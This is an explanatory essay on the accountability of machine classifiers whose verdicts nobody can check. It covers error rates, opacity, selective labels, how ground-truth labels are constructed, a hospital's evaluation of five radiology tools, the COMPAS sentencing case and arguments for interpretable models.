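# Accountability for machine classifiers whose verdicts people cannot check

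## What it means that nobody can check a classifier's verdict

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to a category, or gives it a score, by a rule learned from labelled examples. Banks use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, employers to rank applicants, hospitals to estimate who will recover, and universities to estimate whether a student or a language model wrote an essay. In many of these uses somebody eventually finds out whether the program was right, but in others nobody does. For example, a border official who has a program's estimate of a young migrant's age, but no birth certificate, has nothing to compare the estimate with. A verdict is uncheckable if, when it is used, nobody can independently establish whether it is correct, however well they understand the program. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what could justify relying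 on such verdicts and who should answer for them.

### How a classifier learns, and how people count its errors

Most classifiers come from supervised learning, which fits a rule to cases whose answers people already have. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs of moles, each labelled cancerous or benign according to a biopsy. The clinic sets aside 200 photographs and runs a learning algorithm on the other 800. The algorithm turns features of each photograph (the mole's width, the raggedness of its border, the number of colours) into a score between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weight of each feature until the scores are close to the labels, with cancer counted as 1 and benign as 0. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives least squares as a familiar method, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where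 xᵢ stands for the features of case i, r(xᵢ) for its score and yᵢ for its label.

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold. If the score r is a true probability of cancer, a needless biopsy does harm a, and a missed cancer does harm b, then the expected harm is a(1 − r) from flagging the mole and br from passing it. Flagging therefore does less expected harm whenever r exceeds a/(a + b). The threshold is one half if the two harms are equal, and one tenth if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The clinic has to decide a and b itself, because the 800 photographs contain no information about them.

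The 200 photographs that played no part in the fitting now serve as a held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats this split into training and test data as the one simple trick on which the whole field turns. It guards against a rule that has merely memorised its examples. What the clinic wants to know is the generalisation error, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines as the expected loss on a random future example, and the held-out cases give a statistical estimate of it. Say the results come out like this:

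| | Biopsy found cancer (20 moles) | Biopsy found none (180 moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the mole | 16 | 18 |
| Program passed the mole | 4 | 162 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 178 out of 200, or 89%. The 18 needless alarms are false positives, and the false positive rate is 18 out of the 180 benign moles, or 10%. The 4 missed cancers are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 4 out of the 20 cancers, or 20%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a program that called every mole benign would be 90% accurate and find no cancer. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a program that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic next year.

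The share of flagged moles that are cancerous also depends on how common cancer is among the moles tested. Of the 34 moles that the program flagged, 16 were cancerous, or 47%. If a screening service used the program on 10,000 moles, of which one in a hundred was cancerous, and both error rates stayed the same, there would be 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 7% of flagged moles would be cancerous. The textbook chapter *Classification error* warns that an error rate reflects both the classifier's performance and how common the condition is in the test data, and that it misleads when the condition is rarer among the people to whom the classifier is then applied.

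All of this arithmetic depends on the biopsies. Without them, the clinic would know only that the program flagged 34 out of 200 moles.

### Opacity of the process

Much of the worry about classifiers is instead that people cannot follow how a program gets from the photograph to the score. The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard definition of this opacity while writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity that is not essential can be overcome, so a program that baffles a judge today may be clear to the engineer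 who built it, and to the judge after a month of study. Humphreys had the essential kind in mind for simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the person's limitations. Both disagree with Humphreys about what makes a method opaque, which is a separate question from whether a particular output is true.

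Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), sorted opacity by its source. Companies and states keep some programs secret. Most of the people a program affects could not read its code even if it were published, because reading code is a specialist skill. And even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow a machine-learning program, because it calculates over thousands of features at once, in a way that does not resemble the steps by which people reason. A court order can address secrecy and training can address lack of skill, but neither does much about the scale and form of machine learning. COMPAS is a score that American courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes it as opaque both because the company that makes it will not disclose the algorithm and because it rests on machine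 learning.

The last sort of opacity has two varieties. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). He illustrates the difference with a doctor, who might tell a patient that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, or that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

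Søgaard looks for the source of opacity by adding one property to a model that everybody can follow and asking whether people can still follow it. A small decision tree, which is a handful of nested if-then rules, is transparent, but one with a million rules is not, so size alone can make inference opaque. Size alone does not make training opaque, because in some very large statistical models each parameter is still a simple frequency that a person could work out from the data by hand. The training of neural networks is harder to follow. Two networks that start from different random settings will be influenced by different examples even when they see the same data in the same order, which makes explanations that point to past cases less reliable. A rejected applicant may therefore have one complaint about what in her file counted against her and a separate one about whose cases the rule came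 from.

### An opaque process and an uncheckable verdict

Now suppose that all of this opacity is gone. A lender prints its scoring card: so many points for years in the same job, so many for a clean repayment history, and a loan for anyone above 60. An applicant with 54 points can redo the sum at her kitchen table and confirm that the lender added correctly. She still cannot find out whether she would have repaid, and neither can the lender, because it never lent her the money. Process opacity and the uncheckable verdict vary independently:

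| | Somebody can check the verdict | Nobody can check the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the process | A body mass index above 30 (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as a warning of diabetes: a blood test settles it | A printed points score that refuses a loan: nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid |
| People cannot follow the process | A neural network that flags a mole from a photograph: a biopsy settles it | A neural network that estimates a comatose patient's chance of recovery, where doctors then withdraw life support |

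The columns sort cases, not programs. The same points card gives checkable verdicts on everybody it accepts, because they repay or default within a few years. Nobody can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain when they act on it, but they can a day later, so a forecaster who is wrong too often will be found out. The serious problem is verdicts that nobody can check even later, because there is no record of how often they were right.

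Sullivan gives a philosophical reason for keeping the two problems apart. In her view, the trouble with opaque models comes mostly from how weakly evidence connects a model to the thing it is supposed to be about, which she calls link uncertainty, and much less from the model's inner workings. Her main example is a set of models built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model trained on the same data, with rules that people could read, contained a rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The hospital needed to know who would die without treatment, but the training data recorded deaths among patients who had been treated. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably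 learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it.

The case supports Sullivan's distinction, since the model's measured accuracy was high and it was still unfit for the decision. It also shows that transparency can help more than the two-by-two table might suggest. The researchers caught the error because one model had rules they could read, and because they knew from other sources what hospitals do with asthma patients. Without that outside knowledge, a wrong rule can look as sensible as a right one, even when people can read it.

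### Four reasons why nobody can check

In some cases the fact exists but people cannot establish it. A migrant was born on a particular day, and either a person or a machine wrote a given essay, but the records burned or never existed, or the only witness is the person under suspicion. Officials most want software that estimates age from a face when people have no documents, which is also when they cannot check its estimates. Whether a fact can be checked depends partly on money. Barocas and colleagues mention financial fraud as something that has already happened or not when the classifier runs, though people are unsure which. An investigator with enough time can often settle a single fraud case, but could hardly settle a hundred thousand.

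A disputed concept is a different obstacle, because there is no hidden fact for an investigator to find. If a website asks five people whether a comment is toxic and three say yes, the comment is toxic under majority rule but not under a rule that requires four votes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, point out that different ways of combining annotations can produce different labels. They cite earlier work arguing that a single combined value makes no sense when experts disagree because their worldviews differ. The website can define toxic as whatever at least three of five annotators call toxic. People can then check its verdicts against that definition, but this doesn't help anyone who rejects the definition.

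Often a decision prevents the outcome that would have tested it. A borrower who is refused a loan cannot repay it or default on it, and a defendant who is detained cannot show whether he would have committed a crime if released. The false positive rate of a detention rule is the share detained among people who would have committed no crime if released, which may be hard to know, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. The textbook mathematics of classification leaves this problem out. It assumes, as Barocas and colleagues explain, that actions based on a prediction cannot affect the outcome.

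Schoeffer and colleagues measured the consequences in data on 2,676 patients who were resuscitated after cardiac arrest. The outcome is known for 1,026 of them. The other 1,650 died after the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, so nobody can say whether they would have woken. Anyone who trains a model on such data must decide how to handle those 1,650 patients. The researchers tried ten methods, some based on past decisions and some on estimates from an international panel of 38 specialists. The ten resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method gave no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%. The family of such a patient, deciding about life support, would hear a very different prognosis depending on the method used, and no test on patients with known outcomes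 could have shown which method to choose.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found much the same pattern in a cohort of 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had outcomes hidden by limits on treatment or another fatal event. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the others. When the researchers pushed their own model towards the experts' estimates for the hidden cases, its accuracy on the known cases generally fell. They treat those estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as correct labels. The two studies are not independent, because the physician Jonathan Elmer co-authored both and both use expert estimates that he and his colleagues collected. Together they are good evidence that the problem can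 be large in one medical condition, but they do not show how large it is for loans or hiring.

A lender could test its classifier by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random and seeing who repays, but a hospital could not run a similar test because it would have to keep patients on life support against their families' wishes.

The last reason is that people may be unable to perceive the signal a classifier uses. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting the website Pinterest had, when they wrote, a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation is too weak to be useful on its own, but a browsing history contains many such features, and together they can classify a person's gender quite accurately. A human reviewer who scrolls through the same history will see a list of websites and have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing. In this example the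 reviewer could simply ask the person, so the imperceptible signal removes only the easiest check, which is to look at the evidence again. The problem is more serious when other checks are also unavailable, as when a detector flags an essay for statistical patterns in the wording that no reader notices and only the student witnessed the writing.

Scientists have used instruments of this kind for decades. Humphreys mentions radio telescopes, whose output other instruments must process before anyone can look at it. He notes that philosophers have long argued over whether users must know what happens between such an instrument's input and output to trust what it displays. Astronomers have the advantage that they can test a new telescope on objects they already know by other means.

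People were making verdicts that nobody could check long before computers existed. Doctors, for example, withdrew life support based on their own prognoses before models made any. Schoeffer and colleagues say that those prognoses are imperfect and that some patients have died who would have recovered. A classifier that nobody can check is therefore an alternative to human judgments that were also uncheckable, and it was often trained on those judgments.

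### What accountability requires

People in politics use the word "accountability" loosely, but the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The consequences, which range from a fine to bad publicity, need only be possible. For Bovens, publishing information is not enough, because transparency does not by itself involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, so when a classifier refuses a loan, the lender must explain and justify the refusal.

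Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to declare what they possessed. Royal agents then assessed and listed these possessions. A landowner who declared six oxen but kept nine risked being caught, because an agent could count them.

When a refused borrower complains to an ombudsman, the lender can inform him fully by handing over the scoring card, the training data and the error rates on past customers. He can also get answers to many questions, such as whether the lender used stale data, whether it broke the law on discrimination, and whether anyone looked at the file. But he has no basis for judging what the borrower cares about most, which is whether she was a good risk. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, wrote that accountability "involves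 establishing facts" as well as assigning responsibility and applying standards, and here the ombudsman cannot establish the central fact. He may still impose consequences, but they cannot depend on whether the lender's refusals were mistaken, because he cannot tell a lender whose refusals are mostly wrong from one whose refusals are mostly right.

Some accountability is possible even when nobody can check a classifier's verdicts. Bovens defines accountability in terms of conduct, and a forum can judge conduct without knowing outcomes, as when a court finds a surgeon negligent for skipping a standard precaution. A forum can likewise condemn careless data collection, or the choice to use a classifier at all. People disagree about whether that is enough.

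### Five views and what divides them

Defenders of a right to explanation hold that whoever makes a decision owes the person it affects the reasons for it, since people can examine reasons even where they cannot observe outcomes. Reliabilists, who think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, reply that a good record is enough and that an explanation adds little. A more sociological objection draws on what Luc Boltanski called reality tests, which are organised trials, such as exams and job selections, that publicly settle what a person is worth or entitled to. On this view, learned scores remove the public reasons from these trials. Advocates of contestability focus on what happens after the verdict. They hold that the person judged must have a practical way to get it changed and that somebody must be liable for the harm. Others would refuse to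 automate certain judgements at all.

Much of the disagreement is about evidence. The argument from a classifier's good record works only if somebody can measure its error without knowing the true answers, and if its accuracy on labelled cases carries over to cases that nobody can label. Anyone who relies on appeals, human oversight or inspection has to show that reviewers and auditors can check the verdicts even though they don't know the true answers either.

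## How past human judgements become the standard of truth

The mole clinic had biopsies to compare its program with. Many developers have nothing better than the judgements of people who did the same job before. They collect those judgements, treat them as correct, and count every departure from them as an error. Computer scientists call labels treated this way the ground truth. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the phrase to remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to readings of images taken from a distance. In machine learning, the labels need not come from anything so direct. If four radiologists call a scan healthy, the ground truth is "healthy", even if the patient has a tumour that all four missed.

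### The making of a ground truth

In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), the social scientist Florian Jaton describes a European laboratory where he spent two years watching researchers design image-processing algorithms. The researchers collect images and have people mark on each one whatever the algorithm is supposed to find. They store the marked and unmarked images together as the ground truth, which they split into training and test data. Jaton calls building such a database ground-truthing, and he includes in it the earlier work of deciding what the algorithm should find.

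That earlier work can matter a great deal. The laboratory was interested in saliency, which is whatever first catches the eye in a picture. For years nobody could test a saliency program on ordinary photographs, because people disagree about what catches the eye. Jaton recounts that Liu and colleagues got round this in 2007 by asking only which single object in a picture attracts attention first. They gathered 130,099 images and kept the 20,840 that they judged to contain only one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each image. The team kept only the images whose three rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels, which left about 13,000. Nine more people drew rectangles on 5,000 of these, and the average of the nine became the correct answer. Programs could then be tested on photographs, but only on those where people had already agreed about what catches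 the eye.

The choice of categories matters just as much. Högberg and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and was right 74% of the time. Its developers then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, and a new classifier reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues think nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing what the classifier is for. People who choose a landing site for a rover have to decide which distinctions they need. If a rover would sink in one of two merged types but not the other, the 5-type classifier is more dangerous despite its higher score.

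Human labellers show the same pattern. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes people grading images by how much cloud hid the view. Even with written rules, two people who graded the same image into five classes chose the same class only 47% of the time. When the researchers reduced the classes to good and poor, the labels matched a reference annotator's in 89 to 93% of cases, depending on the session. Coarser categories therefore increase agreement but record less information.

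The next step is labelling, and the budget often determines who does it. ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers, relied on about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. Jaton's laboratory wanted a new ground truth for saliency, with human faces and several objects in each picture, and spent about $950 on 30 online workers. The workers drew rectangles because exact outlines would have been too slow or too expensive. The researchers superimposed the rectangles, used a standard threshold to drop regions that few workers had marked, and spent a week tracing the remaining objects by hand. Of their 800 images, 632 contained faces. During selection, one researcher suggested leaving out a basketball photograph because he knew some of the players, and people look more at faces they recognise. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the ground truth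 would only describe how people look at faces they don't know.

When labellers disagree, developers usually take a vote. They could ask more qualified people to find the mistakes, but those people may disagree as well. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for programs that look for errors in image datasets, had three experts judge which of 400 labels were wrong. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers commonly require at least 0.667 before they call such judgements reliable. The majority verdict still hardly changed when the researchers left out any one of the three experts, so a majority can be stable even when the experts disagree a good deal.

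Uncertainty is also lost when a dataset has no category for it. One of the standard practice datasets in machine learning lists the physical characteristics of mushrooms and classes each as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. Högberg and colleagues point out that some of the mushrooms were of unknown edibility. Whoever compiled the dataset classed these as poisonous and kept no record of which they were. This is sensible advice for people picking mushrooms, but it misrepresents what mycologists know. If one of the unknown species is harmless, a classifier that correctly calls it edible will be marked wrong. *Unsupervised by any other name* (Bechmann and Bowker, 2019) gives a similar example from sensors in the Brazilian rain forest. The people who maintain those databases routinely reject any temperature reading outside a permitted range, so an anomaly can be discarded before anyone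 notices it.

A finished ground truth also needs other people to accept it. Jaton's laboratory tested its new algorithm on its new images, found that it beat all the published algorithms, and submitted a paper to a conference. The reviewers rejected it in June 2014, largely because the team had tested the algorithm only on its own ground truth. The team told Jaton that the older datasets contained almost no faces, so they could not test what the algorithm did. A year later the team submitted the same algorithm and images to a smaller conference, this time presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize.

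Jaton concludes that two algorithms built on ground truths with different targets are simply different, and that no score can show one to be better. I still think the reviewers' worry was reasonable, because a team that creates both the test and its correct answers will usually score well.

 

A field may keep using an accepted ground truth despite its known faults. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studied a benchmark for programs that help design personalised cancer treatments. The benchmark's accuracy was contested, according to Högberg and colleagues, but researchers kept using it because no other working benchmark existed for the task.

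### Whether construction makes the labels doubtful

Högberg and colleagues argue from cases like these that people construct every ground truth, and that a classifier's reliability is "situated", meaning that it holds only in a given context. They answer the objection that a good dataset simply represents natural facts as well as anyone can by pointing out that different choices in building it would have produced different labels. That is true, but some choices are still better than others. A mushroom either poisons people or it does not, and a dataset with a third category for the unknown ones would have recorded more accurately what was known.

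Högberg and colleagues cite findings that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same case. They use these findings to argue against people who regard the expert as an oracle, who always gives the right answer, or as a sensor, who registers what is there without interpreting it. The findings rule out an infallible expert, but an expert could still be right nine times out of ten, and many developers would be content to claim that much.

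They argue that more data would not solve the problem, because no amount of it removes the element of choice. The mushroom example supports them, since sorting a million more specimens by the same rule would hide the doubtful ones just as well. They concede that documenting all these choices takes work, but think it necessary. Their most useful proposal is for researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and see how far the results differ. Recht and colleagues did something close to this for ImageNet in 2019, and found that sampling the images differently could change a classifier's accuracy by a large amount, even when the source and the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

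### Five radiology tools at one hospital

Most buyers of a classifier see only its published accuracy. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied a group of buyers who looked further. They spent January to November 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital that was considering five machine-learning tools. They followed 23 physician managers, observed 31 evaluation meetings, and conducted 22 interviews.

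The managers began with the developers' performance figures, usually the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For the brain tumour tool, the figure measured how much the tool's outline of each region overlapped with an expert's. The managers then asked who had supplied the developers' labels, and chose people to supply the hospital's own labels for a pilot study of each tool.

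| Tool | Developers' figure | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts drew each outline, and a neuroradiologist revised and approved it | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimates bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
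| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | One breast radiologist for most cases |
| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | One radiologist for most cases, otherwise pathology or a three-month follow-up |

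The hospital's choices affected what the tools would do. For example, managers relabelled an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal, which changed how many X-rays the chest tool moved up the queue.

All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. The brain tumour tool marked half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The bone age tool's estimates often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists. At first the managers looked for the fault in the tools, and asked whether the developers had trained them to different standards from the hospital's. Then they looked at one of the hospital's own tumour outlines, found patchy areas in it, and began to argue about how each of them would have drawn it. A manager who worked on the bone age tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

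For two of the five tasks, Lebovitz and colleagues found no absolute measure of performance and little chance that more tests would bring more certainty. One was outlining brain tumours, where specialists use several methods that give different outlines. The other was estimating bone age, where a doctor compares an X-ray of the child's hand with the pictures in a medical atlas. Hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The child's actual age doesn't settle the answer, because the doctor wants to know whether the bones are ahead of that age or behind it. For the two breast tools and the chest tool, professional standards recommend further evidence, such as biopsies, other kinds of scan or long-term records, so someone could have checked more of those verdicts at greater expense.

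The hospital went ahead with the chest tool and, oddly, with both of the tools that nobody could properly check. The future of the two breast tools remained unclear. The managers tolerated errors from the chest tool because it only put X-rays in order, and a radiologist would still read every one. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. But a department that cannot measure its present errors cannot know that a tool makes fewer. The tool might still be more consistent, which the hospital could check by comparing its outlines of similar scans, but this would not show that the outlines were correct.

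Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment with a distinction between know-what and know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can write down, such as the diagnosis "malignant". Know-how is the practised skill experts use to reach a diagnosis they are prepared to act on. A radiologist may look at the patient's earlier images, consider the clinical history, order another kind of scan, or discuss the case with a colleague. Labels record only the diagnosis, not how the radiologist reached it.

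The mammogram tool shows why the omission matters. Its reported AUC was 0.11 higher than that of radiologists. But the radiologists in the study deliberately did not look at earlier images, so that they and the tool would have the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists ordinarily regard failing to look at earlier images as malpractice. The tool therefore outperformed radiologists who were working below their own professional standard, which is much less impressive than outperforming them in ordinary practice.

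The distinction also affects accountability. A radiologist sued over a missed cancer can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted practice, even though her diagnosis was wrong. A classifier trained on her diagnoses learns her conclusions but not the practices that made her accountable for them. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore recommend that human experts keep the final decision wherever the underlying knowledge is highly uncertain.

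Know-how should not count for too much where better evidence exists. If biopsies showed that a tool given a single image found as many cancers as a radiologist with the whole file, and raised no more false alarms, patients would have little reason to care how the radiologist worked. The study covers one hospital and tools from 2019, so it does not show how accurate today's radiology tools are. The pilot results also do not show whether a tool failed on unfamiliar scans or the hospital's label was wrong. The study does establish that a high published score can hide weak labels even from expert buyers, who took months to discover the problem here.

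### The arithmetic of imitation

Suppose experts label 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and get 100 wrong. A classifier that copies every label, including the mistakes, scores 100% when tested against those labels, but it is right about only 900 scans.

Another classifier is right about 950 patients, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the experts' mistakes. On average, its 50 errors will include 5 of the 100 scans that the experts got wrong and 45 of the other 900. It agrees with the experts on the 855 scans that both got right. It also agrees with them on the 5 that both got wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its score is therefore 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, which is 14 points below the copy's score even though it is the better classifier. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%.

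In general, let a be the share of cases that the classifier gets right, e the share that the experts get wrong, and m the measured agreement between the two. Then

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers the cases that the classifier and the experts both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers. With more than two, both may be wrong in different ways, so the second term shrinks. The formula also assumes that every case has a correct answer, because e is meaningless otherwise. That is doubtful for a tumour outline that depends on the method used. Finally, it assumes that the classifier is no more likely to err where the experts erred than where they were right.

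If that last assumption holds, imperfect labels are better than they look. The formula can be rewritten as m = e + a(1 − 2e), so as long as the experts are wrong less than half the time, a more accurate classifier always gets a higher score. The labels understate how good the classifiers are, but they put them in the right order. A developer who knew e could even work back from m to a. (Statisticians try to estimate e from the disagreements between judges, with assumptions of their own.)

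A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent of the experts' errors if it learned from those same experts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that much of the machine learning literature treats label errors as random or uniform, whereas decades of research in other fields suggest that they often follow patterns. Some cases are harder than others, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator may do worse in some circumstances. If most radiologists mistake a certain harmless shadow for cancer, a classifier trained on their labels will probably learn to make the same mistake.

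Without independence, we can infer very little about accuracy from the score. Suppose again that the experts are wrong about 100 of 1,000 scans, and that a classifier agrees with them on 86% and disagrees on 140. If those 140 include all 100 of the experts' mistakes, the classifier is wrong about only 40 scans and right about 96%. If they include none of the mistakes, it is wrong about 240 scans and right about only 76%. The same score is therefore possible for a classifier that is clearly better than the experts and for one that is much worse. To tell which it is, somebody must find out who was right when the classifier and the experts disagreed.

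A classifier can surpass the people who trained it. If the experts' errors are random slips, such as those made when tired, a rule fitted to thousands of labels can average them out and be right more often than any of the experts. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton writes that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied and defined, which is too strong as a claim about what a classifier can do. But a classifier's score against the experts' labels cannot by itself show that it is better than they were, because every slip it avoids counts as a mistake.

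In a recent example, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two automated judges with a panel of human experts. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the automated judges agreed with an expert at 0.59 and 0.55 on average, while two experts agreed with each other at only 0.48. The paper describes this result as alignment with a noisy panel, not as superiority to it.

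### Labels that come from later facts

Some labels, however, come from a test or a later event rather than from the opinions of earlier judges. The developers of the mammogram tool used biopsies. If a tool flags a lesion that the radiologists passed, and a pathologist then finds cancer in it, the tool was right. Enough cases like that would show that the tool was better than the radiologists. Loan defaults and tomorrow's weather can settle disputes in the same way. Researchers can sometimes also create cases whose answers they already know. Högberg and colleagues mention a study that tested how well people and neural networks found artificial nodules that the researchers had inserted into real lung scans.

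The reply holds only where such a fact exists, which excludes bone age and the outline of a brain tumour. Somebody also has to collect it. The hospital could have compared both breast tools with pathology reports or long-term records, but these were expensive and often inaccessible, so for most cases it used one radiologist's opinion. It therefore checked the two tools with the best labels against weaker labels than their developers had used. One manager said that the mammogram model and the radiologist had both often been wrong. Another pointed out that a doctor needs at least a year to find out whether a negative result was false.

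Biopsies also produce selective labels, because doctors generally do one only after somebody suspects cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that initial mammograms in the United States miss up to 12% of breast cancers, and a woman whose cancer nobody suspected is unlikely to have a biopsy within 120 days. Biopsy labels are therefore much better at identifying false alarms than cancers that everybody missed.

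Even pathology involves some judgement. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that many clinical reference standards come from experts' interpretation, and that current guidance recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels may be uncertain. It also warns that a test can look better or worse than it is if its errors are related to those of an imperfect standard. Still, a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope has far better evidence than a radiologist who has only an X-ray of it, so there is strong reason to believe a tool that agrees with the pathologist against the radiologist.

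## The view that a decision must come with an explanation

The fact that a classifier usually agrees with past judgements does not give a person a reason to accept its verdict on her own case. Defenders of a right to explanation argue that power over people is legitimate only if those who hold it give reasons, and that reasons let others find mistakes. These arguments are separate, because a court might owe a defendant its reasons even if nobody found an error by reading them.

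### Reasons and power

In February 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a COMPAS assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, using his criminal file and an interview. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020) that the algorithm was secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had reached its scores. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other grounds for it, but required future reports to warn judges about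 the limits of such scores.

Chesterman thinks a criminal sentence like this is at odds with how courts work. In the common law, a higher court's decision binds lower courts only through its legal reasoning. Appeal judges look for errors in the reasons, and failing to give any can itself be a ground of appeal. He contrasts this with medicine, where regulators may approve a drug that nobody fully understands if clinical trials show that it does more good than harm. A sentence is supposed to rest on an assessment of one defendant, not on a forecast from a larger set of cases, so a good success rate would not make up for missing reasons. Chesterman acknowledges exceptions, such as juries, which do not have to give reasons.

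Secrecy can also hide a forbidden reason for a decision. A judge may not give a longer sentence because of a defendant's race, even if a statistical model suggests doing so, and Chesterman argues that software must follow the same rule. Nobody can enforce that rule without knowing what the software takes into account.

Frank Pasquale, also a legal scholar, made the broader political argument in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies that rate people's credit and reputation know a great deal about them, while those people know very little about the companies' methods. He compared the public to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and cannot tell who is making them or why. A duty to give reasons would reduce the companies' advantage.

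Reasons also help people find mistakes. If a clerk had entered another man's conviction in Loomis's file, Loomis could have spotted the error in a list of the facts that raised his score, but not in the score alone.

### Three explanations of one refused loan

Consider again the applicant who scored 54 points with a lender that requires more than 60. Suppose that the lender's card looks like this:

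| Item | Rule | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 4 points a year, up to 40 | 12, for three years |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 35 points for none, 20 for one, 0 for more | 20, for one |
| Existing debt | 22 points if below a quarter of yearly income, otherwise 0 | 22 |
| Total | More than 60 needed | 54 |

The card is an interpretable model, meaning that people can follow the whole rule. A classifier can take this form, because a learning algorithm can choose the points from the records of past borrowers. The applicant can redo the sum, dispute the missed payment, and see that her sex and address had no effect on the total.

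The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that lenders and courts should use interpretable models from the start. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she objects to the common practice of adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards. If an added explanation matched the opaque model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model. If it matches on 90% of applicants, then for the other 10% it describes a decision that the model did not make.

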